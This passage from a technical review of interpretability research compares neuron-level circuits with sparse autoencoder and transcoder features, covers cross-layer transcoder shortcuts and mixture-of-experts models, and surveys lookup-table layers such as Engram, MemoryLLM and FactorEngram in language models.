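Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A better way of choosing the neurons, called RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP holds each nonlinear function at its current value, so a single backward pass gives every neuron's contribution. Gated neurons multiply two terms, and crediting each term with its value times its slope counts their product twice. If the terms are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the credits add up to $2\cdot3+3\cdot2=12$, so RelP halves them.

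With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, similar to the SAE circuits, which could even include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron once for each position where it matters. Neuron circuits were also competitive in two Gemma-2 models, and a wider SAE made little difference.

Subject–verb agreement is a narrow test, with four sentence templates and only two possible answers. Arora and colleagues therefore also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method returned 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". These match groups that Anthropic researchers had found by using a cross-layer transcoder on another model. Changing a group's activations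 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

Some of the neuron labels are imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These neurons can still be useful in a circuit, because usually only one of a neuron's meanings matters on a given prompt. A small circuit therefore shows that a few neurons account for the behaviour, but not that each one represents a concept. Even a small set of neurons can be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

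### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Two dictionaries can score similarly but contain different entries. When Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of the transcoder and the neurons, 66% of transcoder features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron. Conversely, 41% of neurons had no close counterpart in the transcoder. The transcoder features may be cleaner parts of neurons, or they may be artifacts that the model doesn't use. Similarity to single neurons can't distinguish these possibilities, because a feature whose output vector is an even mixture of twelve perpendicular neuron vectors has a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.29$ to each.

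Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the input vectors as well, across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They first had to decide which of a gated neuron's two input vectors, $g_i$ and $k_i$, is its key. When $x\cdot k_i$ is large and positive, the Swish function changes it very little, so the activation is approximately $(x\cdot g_i)(x\cdot k_i)$. Its slope is then

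$$\nabla a_i\approx(x\cdot k_i)\,g_i+(x\cdot g_i)\,k_i$$

If the two dot products are equal in magnitude, this vector points along $g_i+k_i$ when both are positive, and along $g_i-k_i$ when $x\cdot g_i$ is negative. Each neuron therefore has two effective keys, one for adding its output vector and one for subtracting it. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these as separate entries.

A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector closely matches one of a neuron's effective keys and whose decoder vector matches the same neuron's output vector. The usual threshold for both matches is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders studied, these features form a distinct cluster.

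Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, they make up 37% of the features and 83% of the activations, the highest share in the study. With the stricter threshold, their average share of activations over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%, and was above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower in the first half. Part of the contrast with Ye and colleagues' 66% comes from what each paper counts, since a count of dictionary entries gives rarely used features the same weight as common ones.

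### Do the other features describe the layer's computation?

A feature that matches no single neuron could still be a faithful combination of several. To check, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a transcoder, it is

$$J(x)=\sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}}d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

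where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $f$. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real layer was about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

This test does not penalise a feature merely for combining neurons. Suppose two neurons with perpendicular vectors of length one are active, so that the layer's Jacobian is $v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top}$. A copy of the first neuron has a similarity of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ to this matrix. A feature that merges both neurons, with the encoder $(k_1+k_2)/\sqrt2$ and the decoder $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$, has the same similarity. The other features' low score is therefore evidence that they do not follow the layer's computation, at least for small changes to the input. Even the complete transcoder did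 poorly. In late layers, it scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than an equal number of the strongest neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP layers with approximations and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. This measure can rank approximations differently from reconstruction error. Suppose a layer's true output is $(3,4)$ and later layers use only the first number. The approximation $(2,4)$ has a squared error of 1 but affects the prediction, while $(3,0)$ has a squared error of 16 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

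Keeping only the strongest neurons worked badly at first, with unexplained variance in Gemma 3 4B exceeding 100%, which is worse than always guessing the average. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence, although their reconstruction error remained much higher. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such map. A low KL divergence is also weak evidence that a dictionary has the right entries, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoder directions stayed near their random starting points closely matched fully trained ones on this measure.

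### Stability across training runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated Paulo and Belrose's comparison of runs with different random starting weights, using pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With about a million features per transcoder, some thirty times as many, the number appearing in both runs only about doubled, to 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features.

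Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, but they report an exception in an appendix. For JumpReLU transcoders with about 262,000 features, 67,000 features were stable across runs and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. Most of the public transcoders in their study use JumpReLU, so it would be premature to dismiss every feature that does not match a neuron.

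The starting weights also influence what a transcoder learns. In TopK transcoders, features that did not match neurons kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting encoder vectors, while features that did match neurons kept almost no similarity to theirs. Starting the encoder vectors at the neurons' effective keys raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Evidently, very different dictionaries for the same layer can reach the same training loss.

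### Removing the features for addition

Arithmetic allows a test on a mechanism that researchers already understand fairly well. In a separate 2026 study, Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder with 131,072 features for those that write in the same output directions as these neurons. They found 87, of which 63 matched neurons closely and 24 moderately.

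Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as far as removing the neurons did. The paper's main text attributes this drop to neuron features, but subtracting only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%. Subtracting the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. That explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. Perhaps the 24 carry some of the same signal, and accuracy falls sharply only once enough of it is gone. Subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 also lowered accuracy much further, to 43.7%.

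### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs with transcoder features, and for practically none with neurons.

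With eight neurons, a probe could distinguish the right pair from near misses almost perfectly in each of the six layers. The neurons seem to represent word pairs jointly, as superposition would predict, while the transcoder gives many pairs their own features. The transcoder's advantage over neurons depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with a Matryoshka objective found 21.7% of the pairs, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

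A transcoder can also clarify the meaning of neurons in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors matched one feature's decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. This is the kind of useful recombination Ye and colleagues could not rule out, though it is only one example.

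Neurons also become harder to interpret when their weaker activations are included. In another test, Claude Haiku saw ten passages for each of two features and had to decide which feature a further passage belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range. But on 113 tasks that involved detecting broader concepts, including sentiment and toxicity, single neurons matched or beat single transcoder features in all eight models tested.

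These results are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits, which included neurons from early layers. Their method selects the neurons with the largest effect on one prompt or task, and a neuron can have a large effect without having a single meaning across all text. Shabalin and Piotrowski ask whether individual neurons and features have consistent meanings, and whether those meanings match. In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 56–60% of the features in the last third of the layers but only 13–25% in the first third. A researcher studying strong activations in late layers would therefore lose little by using neurons. For specific phrases in early layers, a transcoder may be worth using. Gemma Scope transcoders also gave more complete attribution graphs than neurons did when only 10 to 100 units per token could be active.

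Neurons can be enough for practical work on model behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 41 neurons in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B that seemed related to apology and distress. They tested the model in conversations where users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. Multiplying the neurons' output vectors by −4 reduced the share of conversations in which the model sounded clearly frustrated from 66% to 31%. Its scores on two general question-answering benchmarks did not change.

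### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders raise a further problem because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. The example is a small two-layer network with four inputs that computes whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. Its first layer checks the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results.

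A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The transcoder had replaced the model's two-step calculation with a lookup table. A learned dictionary can therefore make a model appear to use a lookup table when it doesn't.

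The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In a common version, the penalty for an active feature depends on the norm of its concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of norm one to each of four layers has a penalty of $\sqrt4=2$, whereas four separate features would have a total penalty of 4. If training instead limits the number of active features, extra output vectors don't count toward the limit.

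Similar signs appear in real language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later layers, while single-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two public cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. These results make it risky to infer the number of steps in a model's reasoning from a cross-layer transcoder alone.

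### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, which use every neuron for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This could make individual neurons more specific because the layer has many more of them and because, as Arora and colleagues point out, the routing enforces sparsity.

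Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the word-pair test on neurons in the larger model's routed experts, the best neuron's strongest example contained the right pair 20.1% of the time. This is far above the rate for neurons in dense models and close to the rate for the better Qwen transcoder.

Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron, one for each sign. This leaves little capacity to represent anything beyond the neurons themselves. A transcoder trained on one of these layers did not even copy the neurons well, and only 25.6% of them had a matching feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models, but they tested only one layer of one model. Routing also may not remove polysemanticity,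 since the few attribution graphs they inspected suggested that neurons within an expert still represent features in combination. In Gemma 4, much of the influence came from a shared expert that processes every token, and in most layers the routed experts accounted for barely half of the total or less.

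## Lookup tables built into language models

The analogy's third claim is that a layer looks for a match in a table of known concepts. Such a table is hard to find in ordinary models because the same MLP weights store information and process it. Researchers can instead add a real table to a model, train the two together, and examine what the table contributes. Several released language models now include such a table.

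### Tables with learned keys

Early designs chose entries by content. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a memory layer in which a small network turns the current vector into a query. The layer finds the $k$ keys that have the largest dot products with the query and returns a weighted sum of their values. Training adjusts both keys and values.

Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so each key consists of two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves make a million keys, but the memory has to score only 2,000 half-keys, because a key's score is the sum of its halves' scores. Suppose $k$ is 2, the best first halves score 3 and 2, and the best second halves score 4 and 1. The four combinations score 7, 4, 6 and 3, so the memory returns the entries with scores of 7 and 6. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) uses the same method for larger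 tables, partly because other fast search methods would have to re-index the keys whenever training changed them.

This is close to an MLP layer with many more slots and a strict limit on how many can be active. The address depends on what the vector represents, as in a table of concepts, but the query comes from a single vector rather than a group.

### How Engram retrieves a phrase

A more recent design, Engram, does without the search. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that names and set phrases are fixed patterns, which a transformer wastes several layers reconstructing each time. Engram stores vectors for N-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens. In its main version, it takes four steps at each position:

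1. It normalises the tokens by giving one ID to those that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It applies eight hash functions to the last two tokens and eight more to the last three. Each function gives a row number in its own table.
3. It reads these 16 rows and joins them into one long vector, $e_t$.
4. It computes a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the retrieved content by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

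Hashing is necessary because the roughly 99,000 remaining token IDs form almost 10 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. Unrelated phrases therefore share rows, but two phrases that collide in one table seldom collide in the other seven.

The gate compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream vector $h_t$, which already contains some context from earlier attention layers:

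$$\alpha_t=\sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_Ke_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and $W_K$ is a learned matrix. Ignoring its learned weights, RMSNorm rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$, so the score is about $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With the 2,560 dimensions of the main experiments, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, so small differences in direction can open the gate or nearly close it.

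The formula resembles attention with only one key, so the gate can accept or suppress the retrieved entry but can't weigh it against others. The gate is also the only protection against a bad match, because a hash function returns a row for every phrase, including phrases that never occurred in training.

### The best size for the table

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models. The experts that a token does not use take up memory but add no computation. The same is true of unused table rows, so the researchers could replace experts with rows while keeping the total size and the computation fixed.

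They tried this at about 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. In both cases, the prediction loss was lowest when the experts had about 75–80% of the spare parameters and the table had the rest. At the larger size, the loss fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.4%. Models with only 40% of the spare parameters in experts did about as well as those without a table.

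Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer, while the other had 55, plus a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | No table | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
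| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

These gains are surprising if the table is mainly a store of facts. The score on PopQA, the closest of these tests to pure recall, rose by only 0.2 points, while the score on BBH rose by 5.0. A model with a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters reached 21.2 on PopQA, but that model was also larger overall.

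### Does the table save early layers work?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the table supplying familiar phrases that early layers would otherwise have to rebuild, which leaves more layers for everything else. Their example, taken from earlier research, is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In an ordinary model, the vector at "Wales" represented a country in layers 1 and 2, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. A table of three-token phrases could supply "Princess of Wales" at layer 2. The entry would be the same for every holder of the title, so later attention layers would still have to identify Diana.

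They tested the explanation in two ways. First, they applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at every layer, as if that layer were the last, and measured the KL divergence from the model's actual prediction. In models with a table, the predictions read from each layer were closer to the final ones, especially in the early layers. This fits the explanation, but there is a simpler one. The table may just be adding likely next tokens to the stream, since the last two or three tokens are often enough to guess the next one.

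The second test used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to each other. CKA can compare different models because their vectors do not have to share a coordinate system. For each layer of the Engram model, Cheng and colleagues found the five most similar layers of the model without a table and averaged their positions, weighted by similarity. On the last tokens of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model matched about layer 12 of the other model. This averaging exaggerates the shift at the start of the network. Even if the two models were identical, layer 1 would at best match layers 1 to 5, with an average near 3. But this effect should disappear by layer 3, so it cannot explain a shift from 5 to 12.

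The best position for the table is more disputed. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single table lowered the loss most at layer 2, from 1.808 to 1.770, and helped less in deeper layers. Placing it at layer 1 was worse than at layer 2, which they attribute to the gate having too little context before the first round of attention.

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a similar comparison for its own models and reported in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that the loss was between 1.541 and 1.544 wherever it placed a single table, compared with 1.585 without one. A table at layer 2 raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 2.5 points, and one at layer 25 raised it by almost 2. A table that late cannot give the early layers a finished phrase to build on, so most of the benefit in this experiment probably came from the extra storage, since the table was added to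 the model's other parameters.

The Qwen team also repeated the experiment of replacing experts with table rows at a fixed total size. The loss was again lowest with a quarter of the parameters in the table, but benchmark scores showed no clear improvement. On MMLU, for example, the model scored 67.7 with the table and 68.3 without it. The amount of training may explain why these results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. The Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter, while Cheng and colleagues used about 69 for their 26.7-billion-parameter models. Experts may catch up with a table if they are trained for longer.

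When the Qwen team enlarged the table tenfold, the loss fell from 1.553 to 1.526, but answers did not improve on every test. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.1 to 63.0, while scores on Chinese exam questions kept rising.

### Switching the table off

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with TriviaQA the lowest. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the supplied text. Because the model had never run without its table in training, the researchers considered the results for more complex tasks too noisy to interpret.

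"Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup" concludes that the table is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge". The Engram model would score only about 15 on TriviaQA with its table switched off, but the model built without a table scored 48.8. So the table mostly stored facts that the experts would otherwise have stored, and added few new ones.

It is also unclear whether the table stores the facts themselves or only recognises names, as early MLP layers do in Pythia's recall of athletes' sports, with later layers supplying the facts. Switching off the table would ruin recall in either case, because later layers cannot retrieve facts about an unrecognised name. Replacing one name's entry with another's and checking which facts change could be a first step toward telling these possibilities apart.

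### Tables in released models

DeepSeek has since built Engram into an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the tables cover phrases of two to four tokens and have 196 billion parameters, while the rest of the model has 552 billion. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion table parameters, all in a single module at layer 2, and 125 billion other parameters. It uses the original token IDs because the Qwen team found no consistent gain from normalising them.

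A large part of these tables' appeal is that a system can keep them in ordinary computer memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows while the processor works on the first layer. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the tables in both released models while looking for ways to compress them. Setting DeepSeek's tables to zero lowered its PopQA score from 52.4 to about 15.6. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

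Their compression experiments also provide evidence that the contents of the rows matter, not just the extra pathway through the model. When they stored the retrieved content at about one bit per number but computed the gates from the uncompressed table, accuracy fell by four points. When they compressed the table used for the gates too, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of entities and 1.5 points for the most popular. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model gave the correct answer, Anthony Burgess, while the compressed model answered Ellen Gilchrist.

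On that question, the gate was smallest at the word "The", at 0.035, and largest on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", at 0.20 to 0.26. This pattern was typical. Among two-token lookups in the first module, rows that occurred more than a thousand times in a sample of text accounted for 32% of lookups, but only 3.8% of the total after Chen and colleagues weighted each lookup by its gate and the size of its row. Cheng and colleagues had published examples where the gate opened on common expressions such as "By the way" as well as on names, but their model computes eight gates per token, and they showed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases.

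The gate also depends on context, as its designers intended. Chen and colleagues measured gate strength as the sum of the squared gates across the model's four parallel residual streams. For the phrase "a good", gate strength was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". It varied much less for a typical row. The 90th percentile was about four times the 10th in the later module and twice the 10th in the earlier one.

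Models don't always make much use of a built-in lookup table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, describes a hashed N-gram memory whose average gates were no higher than 0.0141 by the end of training. Its contribution was always below 0.85% of the length of the residual stream vector. Removing it had almost no effect, so the released models do not include it. One suggested cause is that the first two layers already combine each token with the previous three, leaving the table little to add.

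Evidence from image generation also suggests that the benefit may not come from retrieval. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) tests an Engram module in an image generator against controls, including a table of frozen random numbers. The extra gated pathway produced most of the effect, and the table's learned contents added only a small refinement. Language models seem to differ, given the compression results, but the same control would be worth running on them, especially for the gains in reasoning.

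If a table's addresses are known, it may also be possible to update a model's knowledge directly through the table. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses this approach to change facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another released model with an N-gram table.

### MLP layers that are lookup tables

Instead of adding a table, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, turned the MLP layers into one. The Apple researchers trained models in which every MLP layer reads only the original embedding of the current token, $X_0$, instead of the residual stream:

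$$X_{L+1}=X_L+\mathrm{Attn}(X_L)+\mathrm{FFN}_L(X_0)$$

Each MLP layer then has only one possible output per token in the vocabulary. After training, one can compute all these outputs, store them, and discard the layers. For the model with about 1.2 billion parameters, the stored table would contain roughly 6.3 billion numbers, nearly eight times as many as the MLP weights it replaces. However, most of the table can stay outside the processor's memory.

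This makes the MLP layer literally a lookup table, but it removes the second step of the analogy. Attention can still gather information from several positions, but no MLP layer receives the result. The MLP layers therefore cannot combine "Michael" with "Jordan", and they produce the same output for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money.

Researchers can list every query the memory will ever receive. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded how strongly each of the 128,256 vocabulary tokens activated each neuron in the first layer, then grouped tokens with similar activation patterns. The groups included punctuation marks, personal names and places, so similar tokens evidently use similar slots. But token embeddings usually cluster by meaning already, and an MLP with random weights would preserve some of that structure, so the clusters alone are weak evidence of what the layer has learned.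 They also don't show what individual neurons mean.

Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the MLP layers' contribution in steps and found that accuracy fell more on tests of recall than on tests of reasoning. With the contribution halved, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 31.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but only from 52.3% to 50.1% on Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns. However, Winogrande has two options per question, so the model was barely better than guessing to begin with and had little accuracy to lose. PIQA, a test of physical common sense that also has two options, is better evidence because the model started well above chance, and its accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, from 36.1% to 10.9%. The researchers count LAMBADA as a test of recall, but it was designed to require understanding a long passage.

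Separating the MLP layers from context makes the model worse. After training on 50 billion tokens, a conventional model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, compared with 22.1 for a MemoryLLM of the same total size. However, the same MemoryLLM has only 245 million parameters if one leaves out those that can move to storage, and it beat a conventional model with 265 million, which had a perplexity of 23.2.

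Flex-MemoryLLM, a mixed version of MemoryLLM, recovers most of the lost performance. In its strongest form, it moves 37.5% of each MLP layer's parameters into a linear layer that takes the residual stream as input, and keeps the rest as a token table. With 704 million active parameters, it performed nearly as well as a conventional model with 1.2 billion when both were trained on 150 billion tokens. Much of MemoryLLM's performance loss therefore seems to come from removing context-dependent processing, but a large share of an MLP layer's parameters can apparently work well without it.

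*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next design, keeps the ordinary MLP layers and adds several token-indexed tables whose entries are available at every layer. Each layer combines the tables in proportions that depend on the current context, and an empty table makes it possible to use none of them. The tables are meant to help with rare tokens and with words such as "their" and "there", which the researchers found had nearly identical vectors through most of a conventional model when they appeared in the same sentence.

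### Sparse codes as table entries

*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of dictionary, a lookup table and a feature dictionary, in one module. The paper criticises Engram for treating each entry as a single unit. If the entry for "the bank" contains information about both money and rivers, a single gate must let through both or neither.

FactorEngram looks up one-, two- and three-token phrases, but its tables contain lists of amounts instead of finished vectors. The module multiplies each amount $z_{t,j}$ by its own gate $\alpha_{t,j}$ and by a vector $d_j$ from a shared dictionary:

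$$e_t=\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,z_{t,j}\,d_j$$

Suppose $d_1=(1,0)$ concerns money, $d_2=(0,1)$ concerns rivers, and the entry for "the bank" gives each vector a weight of 1. In a text about loans, the gates might be 0.9 and 0.1, so the module returns $(0.9,\,0.1)$. With a single gate for the whole entry, the module could return only multiples of $(1,1)$. During training, a sparsity penalty like the one in sparse autoencoders encourages each entry to use few dictionary vectors.

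The phrase is thus a key in a lookup table, and the value stored under it is a sparse code over a dictionary of vectors. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, this one is part of the working model and is trained to help predict the next token instead of to reconstruct activations. The dictionary is only partly shared, because each hash table supplies the amounts for its own section. "Bank" and "the bank" use different tables, so they have no dictionary vectors in common.

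The Baidu researchers compared FactorEngram with a plain transformer and with their reproduction of Engram, at two model sizes. In the hard retrieval test, the model must find a piece of information hidden in a long text.

| Model | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy | Hard retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M transformer | 23.19 | 48.10 | 22.1 |
| 340M Engram | 22.29 | 49.06 | 15.0 |
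| 340M FactorEngram | 21.29 | 49.82 | 58.3 |
| 1B transformer | 15.57 | 55.61 | 25.7 |
| 1B Engram | 15.60 | 55.81 | 16.6 |
| 1B FactorEngram | 15.57 | 55.80 | 44.2 |

At 340 million parameters, FactorEngram was best on every measure. At one billion, its perplexity on WikiText was the same as the plain transformer's, and its average accuracy was nearly the same as Engram's. Only its advantage in retrieval remained large. The tables added one billion parameters to the smaller models and two billion to the larger ones, so the plain transformers were at a disadvantage in total size.

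The separate gates seem to matter more than the dictionary. When Yang and colleagues kept the dictionary in the smaller model but used a single gate, perplexity rose to 22.85, worse than Engram's, and the hard retrieval score fell to 9.4. Removing the sparsity penalty raised perplexity only from 21.29 to 21.47 but lowered the retrieval score to 31.8. A penalty ten times stronger than the default made the model worse than the plain transformer on perplexity and average accuracy.

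Nobody appears to have shown that FactorEngram's dictionary vectors are interpretable. Yang and colleagues evaluated performance, and their example of separate meanings for "the bank" illustrates the purpose of the design, not a finding from a trained model. Researchers could label the vectors the way they label sparse autoencoder latents, with random vectors as a control.

### Matching text or matching concepts

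Li and colleagues address their table by properties that related inputs share. Engram always computes the address from the exact identities of the last few tokens, whether or not they form a unit. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" therefore lead to different rows, and the table may have to store the same information twice. "The bank" leads to the same rows whatever it means. The gate can help with this ambiguity, but not with the duplication.

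Product keys and the hash tables of sketches that Panigrahy proposed both use addresses based on what the network has computed. *Lngram* (2026) applies the idea to N-gram tables by learning discrete symbols from the model's internal vectors and looking up short sequences of those symbols. In principle, differently worded phrases with the same meaning could then share a row. However, the address is not available until the model has processed the text up to that layer, so the system cannot fetch the rows as early as it could using the exact text. Baykal and colleagues also found that token identity worked better as an address in T5 than either method based on content. Exact text is thus a convenient and effective address for a language model's table, but a model that benefits from such a table has not necessarily learned to match concepts.

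## Concepts as manifolds and concepts as directions

Concept lookup tables and feature dictionaries differ in how much of a concept one entry describes. One signature in the scheme of Li and colleagues tests membership of a whole manifold, while one entry in a feature dictionary measures strength along a single direction.

### The unit circle in both dictionaries

The unit circle needs only one signature, which gives every point on the circle a score of zero. If those points stood for the months of the year, the score would identify an input as a month but would not distinguish June from December.

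Suppose instead that a feature dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced unit vectors. If only one vector can be active, the best approximation of a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest vector has an error of $\sin\theta$. No point is more than an angle of $\pi/n$ from the nearest vector, so the worst error is $\sin(\pi/n)$.

If two directions can be active with non-negative amounts, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. With directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, for example,

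$$(0,\,1)\approx0.58\,(1,\,0)+1.15\,(-0.5,\,0.87)$$

and the error comes only from rounding. The amounts reveal where on the circle the point lies. But the same three directions also reconstruct $(2,0)$ and every other point in the plane, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that a point is on the circle.

More than three directions can still be worthwhile, because the usual SAE penalty grows with the sum of the amounts. The average of that sum over the circle is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which falls toward 1 as the number of directions $n$ grows.

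| Directions | Worst error with one active | Average sum of amounts with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

These figures assume an ideal encoder. ReLU latents cannot exactly compute the two-direction code for three directions, but they can for four directions. Latents along the positive and negative axes compute $\max(0,x_1)$, $\max(0,-x_1)$, $\max(0,x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_2)$, and at most two are nonzero for any input.

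### Circles and curves in trained models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) searches language models for features that need more than one dimension. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, and a feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog would be reducible because the breeds would never occur together.

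To find candidates, they grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and plotted what each group contributed to the reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The radius varied with the feature's intensity, so each shape was closer to a cone than a circle.

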